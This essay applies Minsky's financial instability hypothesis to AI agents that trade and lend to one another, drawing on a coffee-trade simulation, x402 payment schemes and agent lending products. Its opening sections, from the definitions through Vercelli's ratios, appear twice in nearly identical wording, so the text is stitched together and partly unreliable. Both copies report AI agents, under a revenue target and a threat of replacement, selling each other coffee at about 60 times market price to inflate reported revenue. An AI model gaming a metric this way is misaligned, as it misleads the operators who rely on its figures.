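# Minsky-style debt cascades among AI agents that extend credit to one another

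## Minsky's account of how calm periods lead to debt crises

The financial instability hypothesis is a theory of debt crises that the American economist Hyman Minsky developed from the 1950s until his death in 1996. According to the theory, a long run of good times leads borrowers and lenders into debts that the borrowers can meet only while the good times last. A modest fall in income, or a rise in interest rates, can then make many borrowers fail at once. Minsky was writing about firms, households and banks. In experiments, AI agents now buy from and sell to one another, and some deliver weeks before they are paid. Could a quiet period among such agents end in a cascade, meaning a run of defaults or forced sales in which each helps to cause the next?

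*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of two farms, two roasters and two retailers in a coffee trade simulated over 90 days. The firms buy on credit, with invoices due 30 days after delivery unless the parties agree otherwise. On day 14 of one run, the agent in charge of a roaster wrote itself a memo noting that it still owed $1,567.50, with bills due on days 16, 17 and 18. Its customers owed it at least $3,544.50, but $2,806 of that would not arrive until days 19 and 20. The agent expected its cash to fall to about $550 on the morning of day 19, before customers paid, and decided to stop paying invoices before they were due.

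That plan depends on other firms paying on time. If the customers due to pay on days 19 and 20 had missed their dates, the roaster would have had little cash left for its remaining bills and its fixed costs of $30 a day. Under the simulation's rules, a firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt, and its suppliers, which have their own bills to pay, write off whatever it owed them.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, which here include buying, selling, lending and borrowing. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and task. For example, a single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ran the other five coffee firms as separate instances, each with its own cash and debts. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define an instance in much the same way in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treating the interaction history, tools and memory as belonging to it. The operator is the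 person or organisation that runs an agent and supplies its money.

An agent's identity is the key, account or registry entry by which others recognise it and attach a record to it. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate. They also point out that AI agents are not legal entities, so a creditor who wants to go to court needs a person or a company behind the identity. The ledger records who owes what and sits outside the agent's own memory, so a debt remains even if the agent forgets it. In the coffee trade, the simulator keeps the ledger, and an agent that loses its working memory mid-run receives a summary of its open deals and invoices.

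### Uncertain receipts and dated payments

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) starts from a mismatch between what a business owns and what it owes. A firm that borrows to buy a machine must pay stated sums on stated dates, but the machine will bring in money only if customers turn up. Minsky calls this income "conjectured cash receipts". *Finance and Stability* (Minsky, 1993) describes a whole economy as a set of such balance sheets, linked because one firm's promised payment is another firm's conjectured receipt, as the roaster's memo shows on a small scale.

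Minsky's other starting point is that lenders make their profit by creating debt. He uses "bankers" for all financial intermediaries and calls them "merchants of debt" who are always looking for new forms of debt to buy and sell. Bankers are meant to doubt the forecasts that enthusiastic borrowers present. Much of the theory concerns how that doubt changes when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

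An agent can create credit without a bank if a counterparty will accept its promise to pay. Sugiura and colleagues showed how easily that can happen when they gave both roasters a revenue target and threatened to replace them if they missed it. When the model GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, each agent sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Payment was due in 90 days, but the run lasted only 30. Each agent had started with $7,000 in cash and now owed the other $30,000. The debts cancel out, so this was far from a lending boom, and the motive was to inflate revenue. But each agent accepted a promise to pay more than four times the other's starting cash.

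### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorts borrowers by whether their income covers what falls due. Write Y for income over some period after running costs, I for the interest due in that period, and P for the principal due:

- hedge finance: Y ≥ I + P, so income covers everything;
- speculative finance: I ≤ Y < I + P, so income covers the interest but the borrower must replace some of the maturing debt with new debt (a rollover);
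- Ponzi finance: Y < I, so the borrower must borrow more, or sell something, just to pay interest.

The word "Ponzi" does not imply fraud here. Wray and Tymoigne (2008), in *Macroeconomics Meets Hyman P. Minsky*, list three ways a borrower can end up in a Ponzi position. Some borrowers choose it because they expect an asset to rise in price, some are swindlers, and some earn less, or pay more for finance, than they expected.

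Right after defining speculative finance in the 1992 paper, Minsky writes that governments with floating debts, companies that keep reissuing short-term notes, and banks are "typically hedge units". This is almost certainly a slip. By his own definition they are speculative, since they all count on replacing debts that they could not repay out of income. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part I*, quotes Minsky writing in 1977 that banks "engage in speculative finance".

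Suppose three agents each earn 100 a week and pay 8 per cent interest a week, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. This week, a translation agent owes 6 in interest and 75 in principal. A data-collection agent owes 40 in interest and 500 in principal. An agent that resells computing time owes 120 in interest alone, on a debt of 1,500. Then, for one week, each agent's income falls to 30.

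| Agent | Interest due | Principal due | Class at income 100 | Class at income 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 6 | 75 | hedge | speculative |
| Data collection | 40 | 500 | speculative | Ponzi |
| Computing resale | 120 | 1,500 | Ponzi | Ponzi |

The agents' classes changed that week because their incomes changed, and an agent's class depends on its debt relative to its income. No agent signed a new contract or took a new risk.

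If income stays at 30 and lenders keep renewing, the outcome depends on the class. The translation agent pays 30 of the 81 it owes and rolls over 51. A week later it owes 55.08, pays another 30 and rolls over 25.08. In the third week it owes 27.09 and clears the debt. The data agent pays 30 towards its 40 of interest and has to borrow the other 10, so its debt rises to 510, then to 520.80, and after ten weeks to about 645. The dividing line is a debt of 375, on which the 8 per cent interest is exactly 30, so a larger debt grows with every renewal while a smaller one is gradually paid off.

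A rise in interest rates can do the same damage as a fall in income. With an income of 100, the data agent can cover the interest on its debt of 500, but if lenders raise the weekly rate above 20 per cent, the interest exceeds its income and it becomes a Ponzi borrower. The translation agent would remain a hedge borrower up to a weekly rate of 33 per cent.

Vercelli (2009), in *A Perspective on Minsky Moments*, argues that the three classes leave no room for degrees and omit insolvent borrowers, whose failure does the most harm to others. He replaces the classes with two ratios. The first divides current payments by current receipts. At an income of 30, it is 2.7 for the translation agent and 18 for the data agent. The second divides the present value of all expected payments by that of all expected receipts, and a borrower with a ratio above 1 is insolvent in substance. An income of 30 a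 week forever would be worth 375 today at 8 per cent, so this ratio is 0.2 for the translation agent and 1.33 for the data agent, which has a debt of 500.

I think Vercelli's second ratio better predicts who will eventually fail, while Minsky's classes better identify who needs a lender this week.

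## Minsky's account of how calm periods lead to debt crises

The American economist Hyman Minsky developed the financial instability hypothesis, a theory of debt crises, from the 1950s until his death in 1996. According to the theory, a long period of good times leads borrowers and lenders into debts that the borrowers can meet only while the good times last. A modest fall in income or a rise in interest rates can then cause many borrowers to fail at once. Minsky wrote about firms, households and banks. In experiments, AI agents now also trade with one another, and some deliver weeks before payment arrives. Could a quiet period among such agents end in a cascade, a run of defaults or forced sales in which each helps to cause the next?

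In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. The firms buy on account, with invoices due 30 days after delivery unless the parties agree otherwise. On day 14 of one run, the agent running a roaster wrote in a memo to itself that it still owed $1,567.50, with bills due on days 16, 17 and 18. Its customers owed it at least $3,544.50, but $2,806 of that would not arrive until days 19 and 20. The agent expected its cash to fall to about $550 on the morning of day 19, before its customers paid, and decided to stop paying invoices before they were due.

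That plan depends on other firms paying on time. If the customers whose payments were due on days 19 and 20 had not paid on time, the roaster would have had little cash left for its remaining bills and its fixed costs of $30 a day. Under the simulation's rules, a firm goes bankrupt when its cash falls below zero, and its suppliers, which have their own bills to pay, write off whatever it owed them.

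An agent is an AI system that takes actions, which here include buying, selling, lending and borrowing. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and task. A single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ran the other five coffee firms as five instances, each with separate cash and debts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance in much the same way, treating the interaction history, tools and memory as belonging to it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and supplies its money.

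An agent's identity is the key, account or registry entry by which others recognise it and attach a record to it. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate. They also note that AI agents are not legal entities, so a creditor who wants to sue needs a person or company behind the identity. The ledger is the record of who owes what, and it is kept outside the agent's own memory, so a debt remains even if the agent forgets it. In the coffee trade, the simulator holds the ledger, and an agent that loses its working memory mid-run receives a digest of its open deals and invoices.

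### Uncertain receipts and dated payments

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, starts from a mismatch between what a business owns and what it owes. A firm that borrows to buy a machine must pay stated sums on stated dates, but the machine will bring in money only if customers turn up. Minsky calls this income "conjectured cash receipts". Minsky (1993), in *Finance and Stability*, describes a whole economy as a set of interrelated balance sheets. One firm's promised payment is another firm's conjectured receipt, as the roaster's memo shows on a small scale.

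The other starting point is that lenders profit by creating debt. Minsky uses "bankers" for all financial intermediaries and calls them "merchants of debt" who are always looking for new forms of debt to buy and sell. A banker's job is to doubt the profit forecasts that borrowers are enthusiastic about. Much of the theory concerns how that doubt changes after a period without trouble.

An agent can create credit without a bank if a counterparty accepts its promise to pay. Sugiura and colleagues gave two coffee roasters run by AI agents a revenue target and threatened to replace any that missed it. In one 30-day run, with the model GPT-6 Astra running both firms, the agents sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days. Each had started with $7,000 in cash and now owed the other $30,000. The debts cancel out and the motive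 was to inflate revenue, so this is very different from a lending boom. But each agent did accept a promise more than four times as large as the other's starting cash.

### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorts borrowers by whether their income covers what falls due. Write Y for income over some period after running costs, I for the interest due in that period, and P for the principal due:

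- hedge finance: Y ≥ I + P, so income covers everything;
- speculative finance: I ≤ Y < I + P, so income covers the interest but the borrower must replace some of the maturing debt with new debt (a rollover);
- Ponzi finance: Y < I, so the borrower must borrow more, or sell something, just to pay interest.

The word "Ponzi" does not imply fraud here. Some Ponzi borrowers are swindlers, but others choose the position because they expect an asset to rise in price. Wray and Tymoigne (2008), in *Macroeconomics Meets Hyman P. Minsky*, also include borrowers who earned less, or paid more for finance, than they had expected.

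In the 1992 paper, Minsky defines speculative finance and then immediately writes that governments with floating debts, companies that keep reissuing short-term notes, and banks are "typically hedge units". By his own definition they are speculative, since all of them count on replacing debts that they could not repay out of income. The sentence is almost certainly a slip, since Minsky wrote in 1977 that banks "engage in speculative finance" (quoted in Tymoigne 2006, *The Minskyan System, Part I*).

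Suppose three agents each earn 100 a week and pay 8 per cent interest a week, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. This week, a translation agent owes 6 in interest and 75 in principal. A data-collection agent owes 40 in interest and 500 in principal. A computing-time reseller owes 120 in interest on a debt of 1,500. Each agent's income then falls to 30 a week.

| Agent | Interest due | Principal due | Class at income 100 | Class at income 30 |
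| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 6 | 75 | hedge | speculative |
| Data collection | 40 | 500 | speculative | Ponzi |
| Computing resale | 120 | 1,500 | Ponzi | Ponzi |

The classes changed because income changed, and a class depends on the size of a debt relative to income. No agent signed a new contract or took a new risk.

If income stays at 30 and lenders keep renewing, the translation agent pays 30 of the 81 it owes and rolls over 51. A week later it owes 55.08, pays 30 again and rolls over 25.08. In the third week it owes 27.09 and clears the debt. The data agent can pay only 30 of its 40 in interest and has to borrow the other 10, so its debt rises to 510, then to 520.80, and after ten weeks to about 645. Weekly interest on a debt of 375 is exactly 30 at 8 per cent, so a larger debt grows with every renewal, while a smaller one can be paid off.

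Rising interest rates can do the same damage. At an income of 100, the data agent pays its 40 easily. But if lenders raise the weekly rate above 20 per cent, interest alone exceeds 100 and the agent becomes a Ponzi borrower without losing any customers. The translation agent would remain a hedge borrower up to a rate of 33 per cent.

Vercelli (2009), in *A Perspective on Minsky Moments*, objects that Minsky's three classes leave no room for degrees and omit insolvent borrowers, whose failure can matter most in a crisis. He proposes two ratios. The first divides current payments by current receipts. At an income of 30, it is 2.7 for the translation agent and 18 for the data agent. The second divides the present value of all expected payments by that of all expected receipts, and a borrower with a ratio above 1 is effectively insolvent. An income of 30 a week forever is worth 375 today at 8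 per cent, so this ratio is 0.2 for the translation agent and 1.33 for the data agent, which owes 500. The second ratio is probably the better guide to which borrowers eventually fail, though Minsky's classes are still a quicker way to see which ones need a lender this week.

### From calm to collapse

Minsky builds two propositions on these classes and calls them theorems, though the 1992 paper contains no proof of either. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. The second is that over a long period of prosperity, the economy moves from stable regimes to unstable ones.

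The arithmetic above makes the claim about regimes plausible. In a population consisting only of translation agents, income can fall by 19 per cent before anyone misses a payment, whereas in a population of data agents, everyone defaults in any week when lenders decline to renew, even if income has not fallen. This is because hedge borrowers depend only on their customers, while speculative borrowers also depend on their lenders' willingness to renew. Minsky called a financial system fragile when small stimuli could produce large responses, and the population of data agents fits that description.

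The claim about drift matters more to Minsky's argument, and no cash-flow formula can settle it because it is about behaviour. It depends on what Minsky called margins of safety. Wray and Tymoigne give the example of a buyer who expects an asset to yield returns worth $1 million and will therefore pay no more than $750,000, so that the debt stays payable even if returns disappoint. These margins are wide after a bad recession. When projects then succeed, the margins prove wider than necessary, and borrowers and lenders reduce them. Each reduction is based on a good record, and debt rises relative to expected income.

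Several critics, Ben Bernanke among them, have taken the theory to rest on irrational euphoria. Tymoigne rejects that reading, and the point matters a good deal for machines. On his account euphoria comes late and lasts briefly. The slow weakening needs only lenders who judge new loans by how the outstanding ones are doing, together with long-lived assets financed by short debts. If that is right, a lender can reason carefully from its data and still drift, because calm produces misleading data. (How well this describes human economies is a separate, empirical matter.)

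In Minsky's account, borrowing to invest also raises profits, which makes everyone's debts look safer. In the simplest version of his model, total profits equal total investment, so what one firm borrows and spends becomes other firms' profit. In the fuller version, government deficits also add to profits. AI agents that borrowed to buy mostly from one another would produce a similar effect, but it would be much weaker if they spent most of their money on outside suppliers, such as computing companies.

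A debt crisis may not require a long calm first. Wray and Tymoigne argue that once banks could sell the loans they made, they had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay, so a large share of Ponzi finance could exist from the start of an expansion. A new credit market might therefore be unsound when it opens, and monitoring it only for gradual decay could miss the problem.

The last step is a collapse, which can begin when the authorities raise interest rates to fight inflation after many speculative borrowers have built up. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and the net worth of those who were already Ponzi borrowers soon disappears. Borrowers short of cash must sell what they own, and when many sell at once, Minsky concludes, asset values are likely to collapse. His account doesn't require an outside disaster to start the process. The bond manager Paul McCulley coined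 the phrase "Minsky moment" for this kind of turn in 1998, during Russia's debt crisis.

Minsky took part of this ending from Irving Fisher. *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) describes how a rush to repay can defeat itself: "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." Alarmed debtors sell goods and assets at distress prices, bank deposits shrink as loans are repaid, prices in general fall, and each dollar still owed becomes harder to earn. Suppose a firm owes $1,000 and sells its product at $10, so its debt equals 100 units. It repays $100. If everyone else is doing the same and the price drops to $8, the remaining $900 equals 112.5 units.

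Fisher also argued that if the initial debts are small enough, repayment outpaces the fall in prices and the system recovers, and that if prices do not fall at all, the trouble is far milder. The second condition matters for agents because they would have to be a very large part of the economy before their repayments could move the general price level. A narrower version of Fisher's account could plausibly apply to them, in which prices fall only for the particular things that agents own and sell.

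### What the argument needs from AI agents

To carry Minsky's account over from firms and banks to AI agents, five things have to be true.

1. Agents give one another real credit and use it to fund positions that outlast the debt. A position here is anything an agent buys in the hope of later income. The coffee trade of Sugiura and colleagues meets only half of this premise. The invoices are real credit inside the simulation, with no locked-up funds behind them. But roasted coffee spoils after 21 days and the usual invoice runs for 30, so a retailer can sell its stock for cash before the bill falls due and never needs a rollover.

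2. Calm loosens lending. After a run of repaid debts, an agent that lends must offer larger sums, accept thinner margins or ask fewer questions. An agent with a fixed credit limit would not do this, and neither would one with no access to its own lending history.

3. Many agents do this together. One overstretched borrower among thousands is somebody's bad debt. Minsky's unstable regime requires speculative and Ponzi borrowers to make up a large share of the whole. Common exposure, the dependence of many agents on the same model, interface, price or score, is one reason they might move in step.

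4. A shortfall spreads. Losses have to pass from one agent to another through what they owe each other or own in common, which is what contagion means here. *CoffeeBench*'s rule that suppliers write off a bankrupt customer's debts is one such channel, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports failures across models in simulated bank runs and debt rollovers.

5. The debtor persists and must meet its own debts. Minsky could take this nearly for granted, because a firm that borrows in March is usually the same firm in April, with the same till. With agents it is an open question. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, and that agents by default may keep no memory between sessions, which leaves nothing stable to anchor a continuous identity to. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) treats a copied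 agent as a new instance with an ID of its own, and a creditor of the original would want to know which of the two now owes the money. An operator can also wipe an agent's memory, start a replacement under a new name, or top up its account on the morning the bill falls due.

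## When AI agents give credit and when they only delay payment

Late payment is not enough to show that agents give one another real credit in the sense that matters for Minsky's account. A buyer may pay hours after delivery but have locked up the money beforehand. The seller then loses nothing if the buyer runs out of cash, so the buyer's shortfall doesn't spread to the seller.

A seller or lender gives credit if it delivers first and locked funds do not cover the whole claim. If D is the value delivered and still unpaid, and L is the funds locked for this seller, the credit is max(0, D − L). A seller that has delivered 8 against a deposit of 10 has lent nothing. If it goes on to deliver 12 in total without a top-up, it has lent 2, which is the most it can lose.

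### Payments that look like debts

Much of the data on agents' payments comes from x402, a protocol that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025 to attach payments to ordinary web requests. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe the basic version in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. Before the server delivers, a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side, checks the authorisation and moves the money, nearly always in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar.

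Nobody lends to the buyer here, because D is zero until the money has moved. If anything, the buyer takes a small risk that the seller won't deliver.

Some sellers may save time by delivering before settlement confirms. The blog insumermodel, in *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine*, points out that these sellers may be lending to anonymous agents without realising it. This is real credit, but it typically lasts seconds and involves pennies. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis found that more than 87 per cent of x402 payments on the Base blockchain were for less than 10 cents.

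Batch settlement, which x402's developers announced in May 2026, is much easier to mistake for lending. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) calls each payment voucher a cumulative "I owe you". But the buyer must first put money into escrow, a contract that holds it until the seller claims it or the buyer gets it back.

x402's *Batch Settlement* documentation gives a default deposit of five times the highest price of a single request and a minimum of three times. For a weather service that charges up to 1 cent per request, the default is 5 cents. The agent's first request carries a voucher for a total of 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and the third for 3 cents. The server checks each signature and answers at once. Later it redeems only the latest voucher, for 3 cents, along with vouchers from many other buyers. After five full-price requests the deposit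 is used up and the agent has to add money before the sixth, so D never exceeds L, however long the seller waits to collect.

The seller can still lose money in two ways that don't depend on whether the buyer is solvent. First, a buyer may withdraw its deposit after a delay, which is one day in the documentation's examples, and a seller that hasn't claimed its payment by then can no longer collect it from the deposit. The server in those examples claims every minute, so the seller would lose money this way only if the server were down for a day or lost its stored vouchers. Second, a vulnerability report on the security platform Cantina describes how money in this kind of escrow contract can get stuck if the issuer of USDC blacklists the buyer's or the seller's address.

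Circle, the company that issues USDC, locks funds in a different way. Suppose Alice has 100 USDC in its Gateway service and authorises a payment of 10 to Bob. Bob receives the 10 only when Gateway settles a batch of payments, but Alice's spendable balance falls to 90 immediately, so she can't spend the 10 elsewhere in the meantime.

The names of these schemes don't reliably show whether they involve credit. *Open Deferred Payments (ODP)*, by the developer fluxapay, describes a scheme that also locks the buyer's money, and delays withdrawals so that sellers have time to collect.

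### A signed promise without locked funds

The deferred scheme that Allen and colleagues proposed for Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects websites, does create credit. It has four steps:

1. An agent requests a page. The server replies with code 402 and an offer that names the deferred scheme, an identifier for the deal and a link to the terms.
2. The agent repeats the request with a signed commitment to pay. The server can check the signature against a public key in an online directory.
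3. The server validates the signature, attributes the charge to the account behind it and delivers the page. No money has moved, and the proposal requires none to be locked.
4. The server collects later, for example once a day, by card, bank account or stablecoin (a token, such as USDC, designed to hold a steady value).

After the third step, D equals the price and L is zero. The signature proves who made the promise, but not that the signer will have the money. Cloudflare was already running something similar in a private test of its "pay per crawl" service, which charged each crawler once at the end of the day. A crawler that fetched 10,000 pages at a fifth of a cent each would owe $20 by then. Allen and colleagues don't specify whether Cloudflare or the website would absorb the loss if the crawler's card failed.

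The proposal does not seem to have become a product. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, covers x402 and a rival called the Machine Payments Protocol, but no deferred scheme. x402's comparison covers two schemes that require payment with each request, plus batch settlement. Whiteside, of Cloudflare, helped write both the deferred proposal and the batch-settlement announcement, so the developers may have met the demand for delayed payment with prefunding instead.

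### Loans to agents

Some products lend agents money directly. One is Agent Credit, which launched in February 2026 according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026). It lets an agent borrow from Aave, a lending pool that runs on several blockchains. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that such pools are over-collateralised, meaning that borrowers must post assets worth more than the loan. With Agent Credit, a human posts the assets and authorises the agent to borrow against them.

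ustack.app's *Agent Credit* describes the checks. The human sets how much of each token the agent may borrow, with a cap on each transaction. A script then refuses any loan that would take the position's "health factor" below a floor, by default 1.5. On Aave, the health factor is the collateral's value times a liquidation threshold, divided by the debt, and outsiders can start selling the collateral once it drops below 1.

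Suppose the human deposits 1,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the threshold is 80 per cent. The agent can borrow up to 1,000 × 0.8 / 1.5, or about 533, which gives a loan-to-value ratio (debt divided by the current value of the collateral) of 53 per cent. If the price of ether then falls by a third, the health factor drops to 1. The script can't prevent this because it runs only when the agent borrows, so ustack.app's claim that the check prevents insolvency is too strong.

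The collateral is worth more than the loan at today's prices, so D − L starts negative for the pool's depositors. It can turn positive without any new borrowing if ether's price falls faster than anyone can sell the ether. The human has much more at stake. If the agent wastes the 533, the human must repay it or lose collateral, so the human has in effect lent the agent some of their own borrowing power.

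In April 2026, the start-up Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a wallet it controls. Its human operator had completed identity checks, and the company based its decision partly on the agent's past blockchain payments. Neither the announcement nor a second report in The Paypers gives the amount, term, interest rate or collateral. This was probably credit, since the agent could spend the money. But the operator could have guaranteed the loan, in which case it would be weak evidence of how far anyone trusts an agent.

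In two hackathon prototypes, AI agents act as both lenders and borrowers. In ETHGlobal's *Credex Protocol* (2026), some agents deposit USDC in a shared pool and others borrow from it without collateral, with limits that rise as they repay. ETHGlobal's *creditmesh* pairs individual lenders and borrowers, and its loans are undercollateralised. A timer checks every five minutes for overdue loans and marks them as defaults. Both prototypes run on test networks, where the tokens have no monetary value.

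Clawloan, another lending protocol, advertises loans of $10 to $50 without collateral for new agents and $1,000 or more for trusted ones. In *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money*, a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, George (2026) describes trying to borrow there and getting a server error. At the time, in February, Clawloan held $71 and had never issued a loan.

In theory, a lender can avoid relying on the borrower at all. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (2026) proposes that every loan use up part of a sponsor's limited capacity and that losses fall on the chain of sponsors that made the loan possible. The analysis leaves out correlated shocks, a serious gap for anyone worried about cascades.

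Agents of a single operator may also bill one another. For example, a planning agent might order analysis worth 30 from a research agent and promise to pay at the end of the month. This meets the test for credit on the internal ledger. But the same operator owns both balances, so if the planning agent never pays, the operator's gain and loss cancel out. An outsider loses only if the research agent needed that 30 to pay the outsider and the operator declines to cover the payment.

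An agent that spends on a company card has even less debt of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the financial company Mercury lets businesses create virtual cards for agents, with budgets that the agents cannot raise. If such a card carries credit, the issuer has extended it to the business.

| Arrangement | Who lends | For how long | Security | Who loses first | Stage |
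| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate x402 payment | nobody, if settlement comes first | – | – | – | live |
| x402 batch settlement | nobody | – | escrowed funds | a seller who claims too late | live |
| Cloudflare's deferred scheme | the seller | perhaps a day | none | the seller, unless the terms differ | proposed |
| Agent Credit on Aave | the pool's depositors | no fixed date | a human's collateral | the human | live |
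| Bank of Bots loan | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | one loan announced |
| Credex | agents in a pool | undisclosed | none | the pool | test network |
| CreditMesh | another agent | until a set deadline | partial at most | the lending agent | test network |
| Internal accounts | an agent of the same operator | as the operator decides | usually none | the operator | private |

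### How much agents pay and borrow

The number of payments has grown quickly. Grigera Naón reports that x402 had handled about 1,500 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million settlements since May 2025 across the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. Their total value was only $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each.

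Most of that money may not involve agents. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, so he then applied a strict and a permissive test for agent-like behaviour, such as paying varied amounts. Of the remaining money, 0.6 per cent passed the strict test and 7.5 per cent passed the permissive one, or roughly $154,000 and $1.9 million over about 16 months. He estimates that agents paid $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that do one job and keep paying the same seller the same price.

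Other counts differ, but none is large by the standards of finance. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts adjusted x402 volume at about $15.0 million and the Machine Payments Protocol's volume in its first few weeks at about $25,000. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, gives a higher estimate. That entry dates from May, four months before Hodge's smaller total.

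These figures cover payments, and x402 payments are mostly immediate or prefunded. No comparable total exists for loans to agents. The public evidence consists of one announced loan of unknown size, an unknown amount of borrowing through Agent Credit, and some experiments with play money. Uncovered credit between agents of different operators is probably close to zero.

### What prefunding costs

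Agents might not keep locking up money for each seller, because it is wasteful. x402's default deposit is five times the highest price, so an agent with 40 suppliers that each charge up to 5 per request locks up 25 with each, or 1,000 in all, even if it spends only 100 a day. If the suppliers billed it every evening instead, it would need 100.

At 10 per cent annual interest, the extra 900 costs about 25 cents a day, or a quarter of one per cent of the agent's spending. A well-funded operator would hardly notice. But an agent with only 300 can fund deposits with 12 suppliers and can't use the other 28 until it gets some money back. So the demand for credit should come mainly from agents that are short of cash, which are also the ones a lender has most reason to worry about.

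The problem is even smaller at today's prices. With requests at 1 cent each, deposits with all 40 suppliers total $2. Pooling can also free most of that money without any lending. With a single balance of the kind Circle offers, the agent could hold little more than a day's spending and use it to pay any supplier.

Timing gives agents a better reason to borrow, because an agent that is paid on completion has to buy data and computing time first. Bank of Bots argues that an agent stops working when its wallet reaches zero, however many profitable tasks are waiting. George suggests lending the agent the computing time or data it needs for a job, with repayment from the proceeds, which would at least stop it from spending the loan on something else. Operators can also solve the problem by topping up the wallet, and they seem willing to do so. In the Chainalysis data that Grigera Naón reports,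 around 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days.

A bigger source of credit may be the invoices that companies already send each other. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) suggests that buyers' and suppliers' agents could negotiate payment dates and discounts case by case instead of using standard 30-day terms. A 1 per cent discount for paying 11 days early gives the buyer a return of roughly 33 per cent a year, and an agent could weigh such offers on every invoice. The agents would then manage far larger debts than any product described above, though the debts would belong to the companies.

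There is a decent argument that agents need no credit of their own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that they need permission to spend. The company keeps its cash in one place, and software controls which agent may pay whom, for what purpose and up to what limit.

Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, work out a version of this. An agent may only propose a payment. A separate layer checks the proposal against a mandate that fixes the purpose, permitted recipients, maximum amount and expiry date, and small approved payments come out of a prefunded pool. The operator chooses the agent's budget B to minimise

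αB^(−β) + λB, with β between 0 and 1.

The first term is the cost of friction, which falls as the budget grows because the agent has to ask for approval less often. The second is the cost of having more money at risk. Without the paper's additional limits on losses and budgets, the best budget is (αβ/λ)^(1/(1+β)). With β at 0.5, an eightfold rise in the cost of exposure (λ) cuts the budget to a quarter. The model therefore treats the agent's need for money as a question of how large an allowance to set, and it does not include an outside lender.

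This seems right for agents that work inside a company, since the company can almost certainly borrow more cheaply than its software can. But credit can still arise. If an authorised agent orders something and the supplier delivers before payment, the company owes the supplier as it would for any other order. The argument is also weaker for an agent whose operator has little money or expects the agent to support itself. Nobody knows how many such agents there will be.

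### What agents would need to own

Minsky's firms borrow for months to buy machines that pay off over years, so they depend on lenders to renew their loans. Agents today mostly buy things like search results, model calls and data, which they use up almost immediately. An agent that borrows 5 to finish a job and receives 8 for it a day later can repay this working capital loan from that one payment. The lender may lose the 5 if the customer doesn't pay, but the agent doesn't depend on the lender to keep renewing the loan.

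The known or proposed debts are also short. A deferred x402 charge might last a day. Clawloan intends its loans to fund single tasks, and CreditMesh's agents lend, trade and repay in ten-minute cycles. The invoices in the simulated coffee trade run longer, at 30 days, but the coffee doesn't last that long. Agents that traded durable goods could still hold inventory after their invoices came due.

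Reserved computing capacity would bring agents closer to Minsky's case. Suppose an agent pays 1,200 in advance for a year of computing time, which it resells for 120 a month. It borrows the 1,200 for one month at 1 per cent interest. When the loan falls due, the agent owes 1,212 and has 120, so it pays the 120 and rolls over the remaining 1,092. In Minsky's terms it is a speculative borrower, because its income covers the interest of 12 but not the principal. Even if sales stay at 120 a month, it must renew the loan ten times before it clears the debt in the eleventh month, whereas an agent that bought its computing time month by month would need no renewals.

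Lenders that finance computing hardware today protect themselves much better than this. The Defiant's *Bullish provides USD.AI 100 million facility for GPU-backed loans* describes how USD.AI structures its loans for AI chips. The borrower is a company set up to hold the chips, the customer contract and the revenue accounts. Customers pay into a controlled account, and the lender receives its interest and principal before the operating company gets anything.

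Tokens that agents hold as investments could matter sooner, since an agent can buy them in seconds. CreditMesh's borrowers on the test network already use their loans to buy a token that tracks ether, and have to sell it before the deadline. If an agent borrows 100 at 1 per cent for the period and ether falls by 5 per cent, it gets back 95 and owes 101. The token pays no income, so such a loan is Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense from the start, even when the trade makes money.

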